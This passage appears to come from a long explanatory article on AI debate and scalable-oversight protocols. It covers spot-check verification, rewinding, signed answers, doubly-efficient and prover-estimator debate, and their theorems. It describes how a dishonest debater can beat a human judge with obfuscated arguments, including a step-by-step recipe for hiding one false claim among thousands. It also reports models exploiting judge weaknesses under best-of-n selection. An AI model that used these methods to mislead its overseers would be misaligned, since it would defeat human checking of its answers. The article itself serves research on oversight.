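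Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works by commitment and spot checks:

1. The prover runs M in full and lists every query with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, computed with a cryptographic hash tree. The prover can later reveal any single line and prove that it was on the list, but it can't feasibly change a line.
3. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads M to the claimed output. The answers are now just data, so this step involves no oracle, and a standard cryptographic proof is enough.
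4. The verifier picks 2/ε lines at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to O and compares the answers.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be wrong, because a robust M would have given the right output with fewer errors. Each random line therefore exposes the prover with probability greater than ε. At ε = 5 per cent the verifier checks 40 lines, and the chance that it misses every error is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. To get this below one in a million it would have to check 270 lines. The number of lines it has to check doesn't depend on the length of the list.

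If all 15,625 statements in the report are true, 728 wrong answers can't overturn the main claim, so ε is about 4.7 per cent. The verifier then needs 43 judgements. At five minutes each, these take about three and a half hours, while judging the whole report would take 1,300 hours. A debate would need only one judgement, but it would also need an honest opponent. In a proof with the same structure, one false statement invalidates the proof, and 43 random checks would find it about once in 360 attempts.

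The protocol can also reject an honest prover, because one mismatch in step 4 is enough for rejection. With 43 checks, a prover that mispredicts human judgement 1 per cent of the time would fail about a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues give two further protocols for robust computations. Both hold even against provers with unlimited computing power and need no cryptography, but the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation.

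### When is an argument robust enough?

Robustness is a demanding condition because the definition in the July paper requires M to have a margin on every report it might ever be applied to. The majority rule does not meet this condition, because one wrong answer can reverse the verdict on a report with no margin. For such a report, ε is below 1/15,625, and the formula 2/ε gives more than 31,250 checks, over twice the number of statements.

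*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) reduced the requirement to robustness on the input at hand. That helps, but the verifier still has to know ε to decide how many lines to check, and this report's margin depends on 15,625 answers that nobody has collected. For a tree of majorities, the verifier could also require in step 3 a proof that the listed answers would still support the main claim if any 728 of them were changed. A list with at most 728 errors could then never lead it to accept a false claim, but it would also reject true claims with thin margins.

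Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer.

But repeating questions does not raise ε. If five people judge each statement in the proof where all 15,625 must be true, they give 78,125 answers, and three wrong answers about the same statement still reverse the result. The fraction of answers that must be wrong to reverse it falls from 0.006 to 0.004 per cent. Asking more people does protect against random slips. For the spot check to work, though, the argument needs independent lines of support, so that many separate statements have to fail before the conclusion does. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their intuition about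 redundancy into a theorem.

### Oracles with an algebraic structure

In their other setting, Chen and colleagues assume nothing about the computation, but they make the strong assumption that the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, including points like (5, 7).

The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its queries and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point and checks, with one query to O, that the second polynomial's value there is O's answer to the query given by the first. One query is enough because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. With a million queries and an oracle of degree 20, the polynomial for a false list of answers would match the correct one at no more than about 20 million points, out of at least 10³⁸ if the designer picks 128-bit numbers. Barbara and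 colleagues note that their own proof technique fails here because it needs two oracles that differ in only a few places, and different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

A standard method extends any database to such a polynomial. The polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so "one query" assumes that a trusted party has already computed it. It's hard to see how human judgement could fit this setting, since a person can't be queried at a point that lies between questions.

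### Rewinding the prover, or signing the answers

The fingerprint in the July protocol stops the prover from changing its list after it learns which lines the verifier will ask about. Guan and colleagues get the same effect without cryptography. If the verifier controls the computer that runs the AI model, it can save the model's state once the list is fixed, ask about one line, restore the saved state and ask about another. When the model answers about line 900, it has no memory of a question about line 12, so it can't adapt one answer to the other. This guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. It fails if the model can write to storage that the verifier doesn't restore, which limits its use with AI agents that use files or the internet.

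A test of the protocol used a six-pixel digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The procedure M runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and takes a majority vote. With 2²⁶ views (about 67 million), the verifier made 80 queries, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as running M.

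The margin in this test was about 30 per cent, and the researchers had selected images with a margin of at least an eighth on the smallest set of views. They also point out that for a plain majority vote, the verifier could have done without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can be run and how much work it takes, but not that realistic tasks are robust. The report on teaching methods would need 596 judgements, or about 50 hours of work, for the same level of certainty.

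*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids both the opponent and the margin. In its protocol, whoever answers for O digitally signs each answer. The prover can't forge signatures, so it can't invent answers, and the method works even for the odd-or-even question. Everyone has to trust the signer instead, which may be reasonable for a laboratory that signs its measurements or a database that signs its entries. With human judgement, somebody would have to give and sign all 15,625 answers, which is the labour that debate is supposed to save. A model's predictions of those answers couldn't be used instead, because they would carry no signature.

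According to the same paper, no protocol without signatures can both check every computation of this kind and keep the underlying data secret. This limit also applies to debate, which matters to anyone who works with confidential records.

### Tasks for which nobody can write the procedure

In all of these protocols, the verifier knows M but lacks the time to run it. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation. Developers face this case when they train an AI system to do something that people don't know how to do.

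Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by letting Alice write the plan. The researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice proposes a method, justifies each step and carries it out. M now only has to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan. Bob may object at any point, and the judge still rules on a single step. As with NP, people only have to recognise a good plan, not come up with one.

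This works best when a bad plan contains a bad step. Suppose Alice's plan ignores studies that went unpublished because they found no effect. Every step she lists may be fine. Bob can object only if her justification includes a claim that nothing important is missing, and the judge must then decide a much broader question than whether one study is flawed.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorems cover only computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire transcript, however long that took. A developer who wants to apply the theorems to the question "Is this AI system safe?" could replace it with a procedure, such as running the system on 10,000 listed tasks and asking a person whether each response is acceptable. The guarantee would then cover only those 10,000 responses, and the developer would need a separate argument that a system that passes is safe on other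 tasks.

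## Debaters with limited computing power: hidden flaws and fully written arguments

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. Each time dishonest debaters found a way to win, the team changed the rules to stop them, until it reached a problem it couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could present a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater would know that the conclusion was wrong but not where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called these obfuscated arguments. The 2018 theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake.

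### Debates about physics puzzles

*Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first experiments. Two people who understood a problem well argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. An honest debater defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The debaters were researchers and paid contractors. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

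In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters on whatever they liked. The results were unreliable even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. So the team introduced rounds, in which both debaters stated two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to each other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

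Dishonest debaters then exploited vague words. "The iceberg's displacement" may or may not include the air bubble, and they switched between the two meanings depending on which claim was under attack. Cross-examination made this harder, because a copy of the debater had to explain the phrase without knowing how the debate had continued. (Nobody can copy a person, so one substitute was a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.) More changes followed:

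- A dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading in combination. The new rules let the honest side dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.
- A dishonest debater could steer the debate back to the same point forever. Under the new rules, choosing the next topic cost a debater a small part of the score.
- A debater who said 99.99 per cent when the honest figure was 98 per cent would win 98 times in 100. The team replaced winning and losing with a score for the accuracy of each stated probability.

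The team also screened the judges because online workers had been inattentive. A new judge had to answer all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who might have solved the puzzles alone.

### Flaws that neither side can find

None of these rules helped against a long argument with a hidden flaw. Barnes found an early case when she played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet reaches further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't identify the wrong step.

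Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if a few wrong steps make it invalid, it has too many steps to search, and neither debater knows where the wrong ones are. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The judge can't accept this as a refutation, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments about similar questions were also long and fragile. Two of them already had around 30 points each with less than half of the argument written out. The biggest disagreement at the end points was between probabilities of 96 per cent and nearly 100 per cent, which would be hard for a lay judge to settle.

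Researchers built these examples on purpose and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that people can obfuscate in ordinary language, but not how often AI debaters would do so. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem several years earlier.

The recipe is simple. Alice, who has to defend a false answer, looks for a relevant subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. At least one of these must be false, but she doesn't know which. In formal logic the recipe works exactly:

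1. F is false, and A is a statement that both debaters consider 50 per cent likely. Alice defends F with two claims, "A" and "if A then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first one is.
2. Alice now has to defend each of these claims in turn. For a claim X, she picks a new 50 per cent statement B and asserts "if B then X" and "if (if B then X) then X". If X is true, both hold. If X is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B.
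3. Each further level doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. After 14 levels there are 16,384 claims.

This works even if Alice knows no more than Bob. Each of her claims is almost certainly true, so she could pass every test of sincerity on any single one.

### A number that is composite, with factors nobody can name

Mathematics offers a precise example of the asymmetry between making and refuting such an argument. Computers can prove that a number is composite (not prime) without finding a factor. One method uses Fermat's theorem that 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, if n is an odd prime. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. This proves that 15 is composite without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

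Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A test like this proves in moments that it is composite, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor from X upwards (other than itself).

Bob has run the test, so he knows that Alice is wrong. To continue the debate, he has to choose one of her two claims. Alice can confine the search to numbers below 2¹⁰²⁴, since the smaller factor must lie there, and she chooses X so that this factor seems equally likely to be on either side. If Bob could reliably pick the false claim, he could find the factor in about 1,024 rounds of halving the range. Any strategy that always won him this debate would therefore also give a fast method of factoring.

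If Bob guesses instead, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸. The judge will almost always divide RSA-2048 by some other number, find a remainder, and rule for Alice. Alice can also say that Bob's proof must contain a mistake somewhere, just as he says about hers.

The example depends on what the debaters can compute, because an argument that is obfuscated for one pair can be transparent to a stronger pair. The public record for RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when two factorisations with the help of AI coding agents raised it to 896. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit number, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). A Bob with comparable hardware could factor that number before the debate and pick the right half every time. Factoring RSA-2048, which has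 2,048 bits, would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, by the standard running-time formula for the number field sieve, the usual method for numbers of this size.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than checking his short proof, so his failure to find Alice's mistake is much weaker evidence of a sound argument than her failure to find one in his proof. They worry more about arguments where the honest side can't explain the difference. Mathematicians have sometimes believed an incorrect proof for years.

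### The odds of finding one flaw in 15,625

In the version of the teaching-methods report where a claim is true only if all five of its supports are true, suppose that exactly one of the 15,625 basic statements is false. If Bob knows that the main claim is wrong but not why, he picks one of five supports at random, six times in a row. His chance of reaching the false statement in a single debate is 1 in 15,625, so he would need about 10,800 independent debates to have an even chance of finding it at least once.

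Under the majority rule, Bob's odds depend on how much Alice asserts. If she says that all 15,625 statements are true and the main claim is false, at least 729 statements must be false. A random challenge then finds one in at least one debate out of 21. But a careful Alice would concede two of every five supports and assert only the other three. Her argument then has 729 statements, all of which must be true for it to hold. Only one of them may be false, and Bob's random challenge would find it in one debate out of 729.

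Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if random challenges would find its flaws. The argument must either be small or have enough margin that only many errors together could make it fail. They add that "small" is relative to the computation used in training. If training ran a million debates over the same all-must-hold report, random challenges would hit the flaw about 64 times, which might be enough for Bob to learn where it is. Knowing this wouldn't help him with a new report that has a different flaw.

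Limiting the debaters' computing power severely reduced the range of problems that debate was expected to solve. Debate between unlimited players reaches PSPACE, and cross-examination had extended this to problems with exponentially long proofs. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano now expected no more than MA. As in NP, anything in MA has an argument short enough to write down, but the algorithm checking it may flip coins and make occasional errors.

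### How other researchers replied

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2021 that these results were not too discouraging. The puzzles are designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with physics doctorates, and someone who can solve a puzzle one way often can't judge another approach to it. Confusing debates about such puzzles are weak evidence about debates on subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Leading physicists also had not examined the arguments, and they might have learned to find the flaws with a few weeks of practice.

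This weakens the physics evidence but not the logical construction, which only requires relevant statements that both sides are unsure about. Better debaters are unsure about fewer such statements, but even the world's best experts on factoring are unsure about some.

Ngo also pointed out that the rules gave debaters no way to make predictions and test them. Science advanced quickly once people stopped relying on argument alone. In the pipe debate, an experiment with two real pipes could have settled how far the water goes. For the report on teaching methods, a new trial might test the main claim directly, but it could take years and would mostly replace the debate rather than fix it.

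Ngo's last objection was to Barnes and Christiano's goal of finding a method that could draw out everything a model knows. He thought this unrealistic, since people can't put all of their own knowledge into words either, and considered debate useful if it reached part of what a model knows. This is a reasonable standard for a safety assessment, provided somebody can identify which part, because a debate that works on most questions gives little assurance if it fails on those about dangerous plans.

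In the discussion of the 2020 results, one reader suggested that the honest side should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion often rests on experience. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy but be unable to justify this to a layperson. Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, in language the judge can understand, so that each can quote the other's weak points. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, though it resembles how debate would probably run in practice.

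### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned that idea into a theorem in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. In their model, called doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, and the judge must do far less work. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

The question has to come as a procedure M with queries to human judgement, O. In the simplest version, O gives the same answer every time. (A later section covers the version in which human answers vary at random.) If Alice claims that M outputs "yes" and Bob denies it, the debate has three steps:

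1. Alice writes a transcript of M from start to finish, with the result of every step. Where M asks for a human judgement, she writes down what she predicts a person would say.
2. Bob runs M himself and compares his results with hers. He names one line that he says is wrong, together with the earlier lines that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step. If the step is a human judgement, the judge puts that one question to a person. Alice wins if her line is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

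If the true answer is "yes", Alice can write a transcript without errors, so Bob has none to point to. If the true answer is "no", any transcript that ends in "yes" must depart from the correct one somewhere. The first line that differs doesn't follow from the correct lines before it. Bob finds that line by comparing the two transcripts, and it fails the judge's check. With this kind of judge the honest side always wins, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

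Alice gains nothing from unlimited computing power, because she has to write down every line and Bob can recompute each one. Obfuscation fails for the same reason, since it works only when there are claims that neither debater can settle, and a fully written transcript has none as long as both debaters can predict the human judgements.

These rules change the outcome of the primality dispute. If M is Fermat's test, the transcript has about 2,000 squarings and a few simpler operations. Bob can repeat them all, and he wins if Alice falsifies one. If M tries every possible divisor, the transcript would have around 10³⁰⁸ lines. Alice can't write it, so she can't hide anything in it. The designer has to choose an M that the debaters can finish running.

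### A version in which Alice supplies a proof

When Alice has to supply her own plan, as she did for the caffeine question, she first states a witness w, which is a proposed solution or proof. The debate then continues as before, with M as the procedure that checks w. If the answer is "yes", there is a witness that M accepts, and Alice can defend it. If the answer is "no", M rejects every witness, so any transcript that ends in acceptance contains an error for Bob to find.

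The theorem assumes that the honest debater is given w, so its bound covers the work of checking and defending w but not the work of finding it. This suits an AI system that can already produce a good plan but has to convince somebody else that the plan is good. The theorem gives no guarantee for a system that can't find the plan.

The table gives the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove for a fixed human judgement. T is the number of steps M takes, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of one query.

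| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Queries to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript and a witness, with cross-examination | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |

In these protocols the judge checks a single step of M, so O(1) means at most one question to a person. With halving, Alice and Bob still have to run all of M to know what to say, and the judge reads complete descriptions of M's memory. In the other two protocols, the judge looks up only a few lines. For a million-step procedure, log T is about 20, so the judge's time is roughly 20 times the length of one query, up to a constant factor.

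The computer-checked proof, written in Lean, covers only part of this. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it establishes the theorem for human answers that vary at random, and it counts only queries, not other computing steps. It doesn't treat the results in the table separately. These limits matter little, because the proofs of the two protocols without a witness take a paragraph or two each and a reader can check them directly. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the formalised result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper a baby step.

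### What the honest side has to pay

In the all-must-hold report, Alice must write down 15,625 predicted judgements and 3,906 conclusions drawn from them, and Bob must go through the same list. If one statement is false, he names it, and a person spends five minutes checking it. Bob now wins every such debate, whereas random challenges would win him one in 15,625. The human effort is the same in both cases, but here the two AI systems have each done the equivalent of 1,300 hours of reading.

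Current AI systems may well be able to do this. At 1,000 words of reasoning per statement, each side would produce about 16 million words. But the amount of writing grows with the size of the argument. The report with 60 levels rests on about 10⁴² statements, too many for any debater to write down.

Alice must also predict human judgements very accurately, a requirement that the summary "constant human judgement" leaves out. The judge rules on a single line, so one wrong prediction can lose her the debate even if her conclusion is right. If she predicts human judgements correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and her errors are independent, she will get about 16 of the 15,625 wrong, and her chance of an error-free transcript is about one in six million. Bob still has to notice a mistake, and he might not if he is a copy of the same model and shares it, but completeness is supposed to hold against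 every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with only approximate knowledge of human judgement as an open problem.

Barnes and Christiano had noticed a simpler option when there is enough computing power to write out the full transcript. A model trained to imitate a human judge could read all of it and look for flaws, without any debate. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to search hard for flaws and a real person to judge the disputed line, so an error in the imitation doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

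### When the AI's own reasoning is much shorter

An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving grant that a version in human-sized steps should exist, because human judgement is itself a computation, and computers of different designs can generally simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be too large to be practical. For example, training might compress patterns from an enormous body of text into a quick rule of thumb whose human-readable justification could be as long as the text.

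Debaters can write much less if they expand only the part of an argument in dispute. Suppose the AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each step would take 1,000 human-sized steps to justify. The full argument has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one. She writes 2,000 steps, 99.8 per cent fewer than in the full argument.

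This works if Bob knows which step is wrong. But Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with claims that neither of them can evaluate, one of which is false. Bob then has to either expand all 1,000, which brings back the full million, or guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The debate was short because most of the argument was left unwritten, and the flaw can be in the unwritten part.

Brown-Cohen and Irving tried to fix the idea by letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer the type of question she relies on. In the factoring dispute, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which interval contains a factor. Only Bob knows the answer, so a confident wrong reply would show that Alice can't answer such questions. A question whose answer only its author can know is a trapdoor question.

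Only some types of problem allow trapdoor questions. A cryptographic hash function scrambles data into a short code that nobody can predict or reverse. Suppose the task is to find a w that, combined with a given x, produces a given code y. Bob can choose x and w first and then compute y, so he already knows a solution. If the code must instead be all zeros, he can't do this, because finding even one solution is as hard for him as for Alice.

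The fresh copy of Alice also has a simple defence, which is to admit that it doesn't know. Irving agreed in the discussion that Bob would then have to show that his question is as hard as the ones in the debate, and that nobody knew how to state this similarity in a useful form. In prover-estimator debate, the subject of the next section, the second debater gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

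### Working out which case applies

An assessor can start evaluating a particular use of debate by estimating how long the complete, human-checkable argument would be. An estimate to the nearest factor of ten is often enough.

| Question | Length of the full argument | What the honest debater can do |
|---|---|---|
| What does this million-step program output? | About 10⁶ steps | Rerun it and find any error |
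| Is every clause, and every pair of clauses, in a 300-clause contract sound? | 45,150 judgements | Write out or check all of them |
| Does the six-level report's main claim hold? | 15,625 judgements | Write out or check all of them |
| Does the 60-level report's main claim hold? | About 10⁴² judgements | Guess, unless the errors must be widespread |
| Is RSA-2048 prime, by trying every divisor? | About 10³⁰⁸ divisions | Use a different procedure |
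| Is an expert's intuition about a physics puzzle right? | Unknown | Perhaps recognise the error without locating it |

The last row probably describes many of the questions people would most like to ask an advanced AI system. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more claims than they can support with a written argument that a layperson could check step by step. A system that reached its answer by following a procedure can write the procedure out. But if it recognised a pattern after seeing millions of examples, it may construct the written argument only afterwards, and nobody knows in advance how long a faithful one would have to be.

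Successful experiments deserve the same scrutiny, because many of them use questions with short, complete evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debates about a story that the judge couldn't read. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges did significantly better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. The story contained all the evidence, and both debaters could read it in full. In *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), language models proposed and criticised solutions to programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Picking the best of ten attempts, which the researchers used as a stand-in for training, improved accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, but sometimes also favoured attempts that exploited the judge's weaknesses. The critic could again read the whole proposed solution. Neither experiment tests what happens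 when the evidence is too large to write out.

When the length is uncertain, the assessor can measure how well Bob finds flaws, for example by taking correct arguments of realistic size, changing one step in each, and counting how often he locates the change. A score near 100 per cent is necessary but not sufficient, because random changes produce ordinary mistakes, while a dishonest debater in training would look for mistakes that Bob misses.

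For tasks such as "find the best design", Irving suggested also checking whether the verdict changes when Bob gets more computing time, since Alice may have stopped looking too early and Bob can often find something better. If ten times as much time changes the verdict, Bob had been missing flaws. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence, because Bob still couldn't factor RSA-2048 with ten times as much time. Barnes hoped researchers could show that obfuscation is possible only in recognisable circumstances, because Alice has to spread her error thinly over very many claims without contradicting herself. Until someone shows this, an assessor who can't get the full argument in writing needs evidence that the argument would survive a fair number of errors.

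## Prover-estimator debate

Recursive debate fails on obfuscated arguments because Bob has to choose the subclaim that contains the flaw, and sometimes nobody can feasibly work out which one that is. Prover-estimator debate removes this choice. Alice, now called the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. If he knows that one of five subclaims is false but not which, he can give each 80 per cent. Alice then has to find a wrong estimate and predict whether it is too high or too low.

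Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, alongside a paper that proves a theorem about it. The paper's main theorem contained an error, which a revision corrected in July 2026.

### A debate in six rounds

In the report on teaching methods, a claim is true if at least three of its five supports are true. Suppose that, at every point, either at least four of the five supports are true or at least four are false.

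1. Alice answers the main question, for example that the method does improve exam results. Bob states the probability that this main claim is true. A random draw comes out "true" with the probability Bob stated, and Alice earns 1/128 of a point if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the main claim into its five findings.
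3. Bob gives a probability for each finding. He can make these conditional, for example by saying that the second finding will probably fail if the first one does.
4. Another random draw makes each finding true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and the majority rule turns the five results into a verdict, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, times 1/64. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
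5. Alice picks one of the findings, and the debate continues on it in the same way. The stakes double every round, from 1/64 in the first to 1/2 in the sixth.
6. After six rounds the debate has reached a basic statement. A person judges it. Alice earns or loses the difference between this judgement and Bob's last probability, at full stakes, depending on whether she predicted the direction of his error correctly.

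Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

The check in step 4 compares Bob's numbers only with each other. Suppose he gives the main claim a 60 per cent probability, but his estimates for the findings imply a 90 per cent chance that a majority of them are true. If Alice says "too low", she earns (0.9 − 0.6)/64 on average. Bob can avoid this loss by keeping his numbers consistent, but then any error in them carries into the next round, where the stakes are higher, and eventually reaches the human judge.

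Alice could still try to tailor the evidence at the bottom of the debate to the earlier rounds, so the protocol gets that evidence from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen them.

An honest Alice has to answer only 30 subclaims, five in each of the six rounds. In doubly-efficient debate she would have to write down 15,625 predicted judgements. She has fewer to answer here because she can answer the upper claims without going through everything beneath them. This would suit an AI system that recognises a right answer much faster than it can justify it.

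### How far an error can spread

The doubling of the stakes depends on a property of the argument called stability. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ times ε. (Query complexity has the same number under the name of fractional block sensitivity.)

Suppose 40 of 60 trials support a drug, and the rule is that the drug works if more than half of the trials support it. The conclusion is overturned if at least ten of the 40 supporting trials are wrong. Bob wants to cast as much doubt on the drug as he can while changing his estimate for each trial by only one percentage point. He divides the 40 trials into four groups of ten and says that each group has a 1 per cent chance of failing together, and that two groups never fail at once. Each trial now has a 99 per cent chance of being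 sound, but the conclusion has only a 96 per cent chance of being true. The error has grown by a factor of four, so ρ = 4. Bob can't do better, because 40 trials at 1 per cent each give 0.4 expected failures, and overturning the conclusion takes at least ten failures, so the chance of overturning it is at most 0.4/10, or 4 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the report. If four of the five supports are true, two have to fail, so ρ = 4/2 = 2. If all five are true, three have to fail, so ρ = 5/3. If only three are true, any one failure is enough, so ρ = 3. In the version where all five supports must be true, ρ = 5.

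### The error in the 2025 theorem

The 2025 preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the second finding holds given that the first one failed. The revised definition instead limits the error in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is its probability with the other subclaims averaged out.

The difference matters when errors come in clusters. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated stability with an argument in which Bob believes each subclaim at 90 per cent and should therefore believe the main claim at, say, 95 per cent, so he is less uncertain about the main claim than about each subclaim. Suppose an argument has five findings, all true, and the main claim holds if a majority of them do. If Bob gives each finding a 90 per cent chance and treats failures as independent, the main claim gets a 99.1 per cent chance. But if he says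 that findings only fail three at a time, with every group of three equally likely, he can still give each finding a 90 per cent chance while the main claim drops to 83.3 per cent.

In this scenario, once one finding has failed, each of the others fails half the time. The old definition considered only conditional errors below a small ε, so it set no limit on the effect of this conditional probability, which is off by 50 points. The new definition covers the case and gives the correct factor of 5/3. It also means that ρ is at least 1 for any split in which the subclaims can change the verdict, because Bob can always make all the necessary failures happen together. Stability in the corrected sense can therefore keep errors from growing too fast, but can't make them shrink.

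### What the debaters have to know

The theorem also requires the honest argument to be A-provable, which means that a single strategy available to Alice can correctly answer any subclaim the argument might raise, though she doesn't have to answer them all in one debate. The argument that RSA-2048 is prime because neither of two intervals contains a factor fails this requirement, since Alice can't say which interval is free of factors. A true argument also fails if it contains a step beyond her abilities.

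In the discussion under the announcement, Irving explained why stability alone isn't enough. A designer could extend a problem to a low-degree polynomial, as in the proof of IP = PSPACE. A false answer then disagrees with the correct one at almost every point, so the problem seems to have plenty of independent evidence. But Alice may have no feasible way to evaluate the polynomial at those points. Without A-provability, this trick would make nearly any problem count as stable.

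Bob needs access to the same knowledge as Alice. In the proof, he can consult her strategy as often as his limit on total computation allows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theorem assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, which for language models means the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, or a very different model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways that Bob can't defend against. The assumption doesn't cover using an older, trusted model as the estimator for a newer one.

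### The theorem

Let L(x) be the right answer to a question x, A(x) Alice's answer, V her total payoff and d the number of rounds. The questions come from some fixed distribution. Theorem 6.1 has two halves:

- Completeness: if the honest argument is A-provable and ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use and every η above zero, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her to E[V] ≤ P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

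E[V] is Alice's average payoff, and P[A(x) = L(x)] is the share of questions she answers correctly. In the report, ρ is 2 and d is 6, so the payoff for honesty is at least 1/128. If Alice answers a fifth of the questions wrongly, a well-chosen strategy for Bob can limit her average payoff to 0.8/128 plus η. Each of the two conditions in the completeness half may fail on a small share γ of the questions, in which case the guarantee covers the remaining 1 − 2γ.

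This differs from the guarantees in earlier protocols, where the honest side wins. Here the judge may be unable to tell from a single debate who was right, and only the average payoffs favour honesty. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, and Li and colleagues point out that this dependence may be complicated.

Theorem 6.2 uses these payoffs to bound how often Alice answers incorrectly. It assumes that training reaches, or nearly reaches, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. According to the revised proof, Alice is then wrong on less than a fraction 5ε of the questions. Up to 2ε comes from questions where the honest argument fails one of the two conditions. Bob's imperfect probabilities account for another ε, and the last 2ε allows for training that stops slightly short of the equilibrium. With ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees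 that more than 75 per cent of the answers are right.

### Why an honest prover earns her payoff

Suppose the main claim is true, and Bob dishonestly assigns it a probability of 40 per cent. Alice then matches the first random draw only 40 per cent of the time, so Bob saves 0.6/128 on average.

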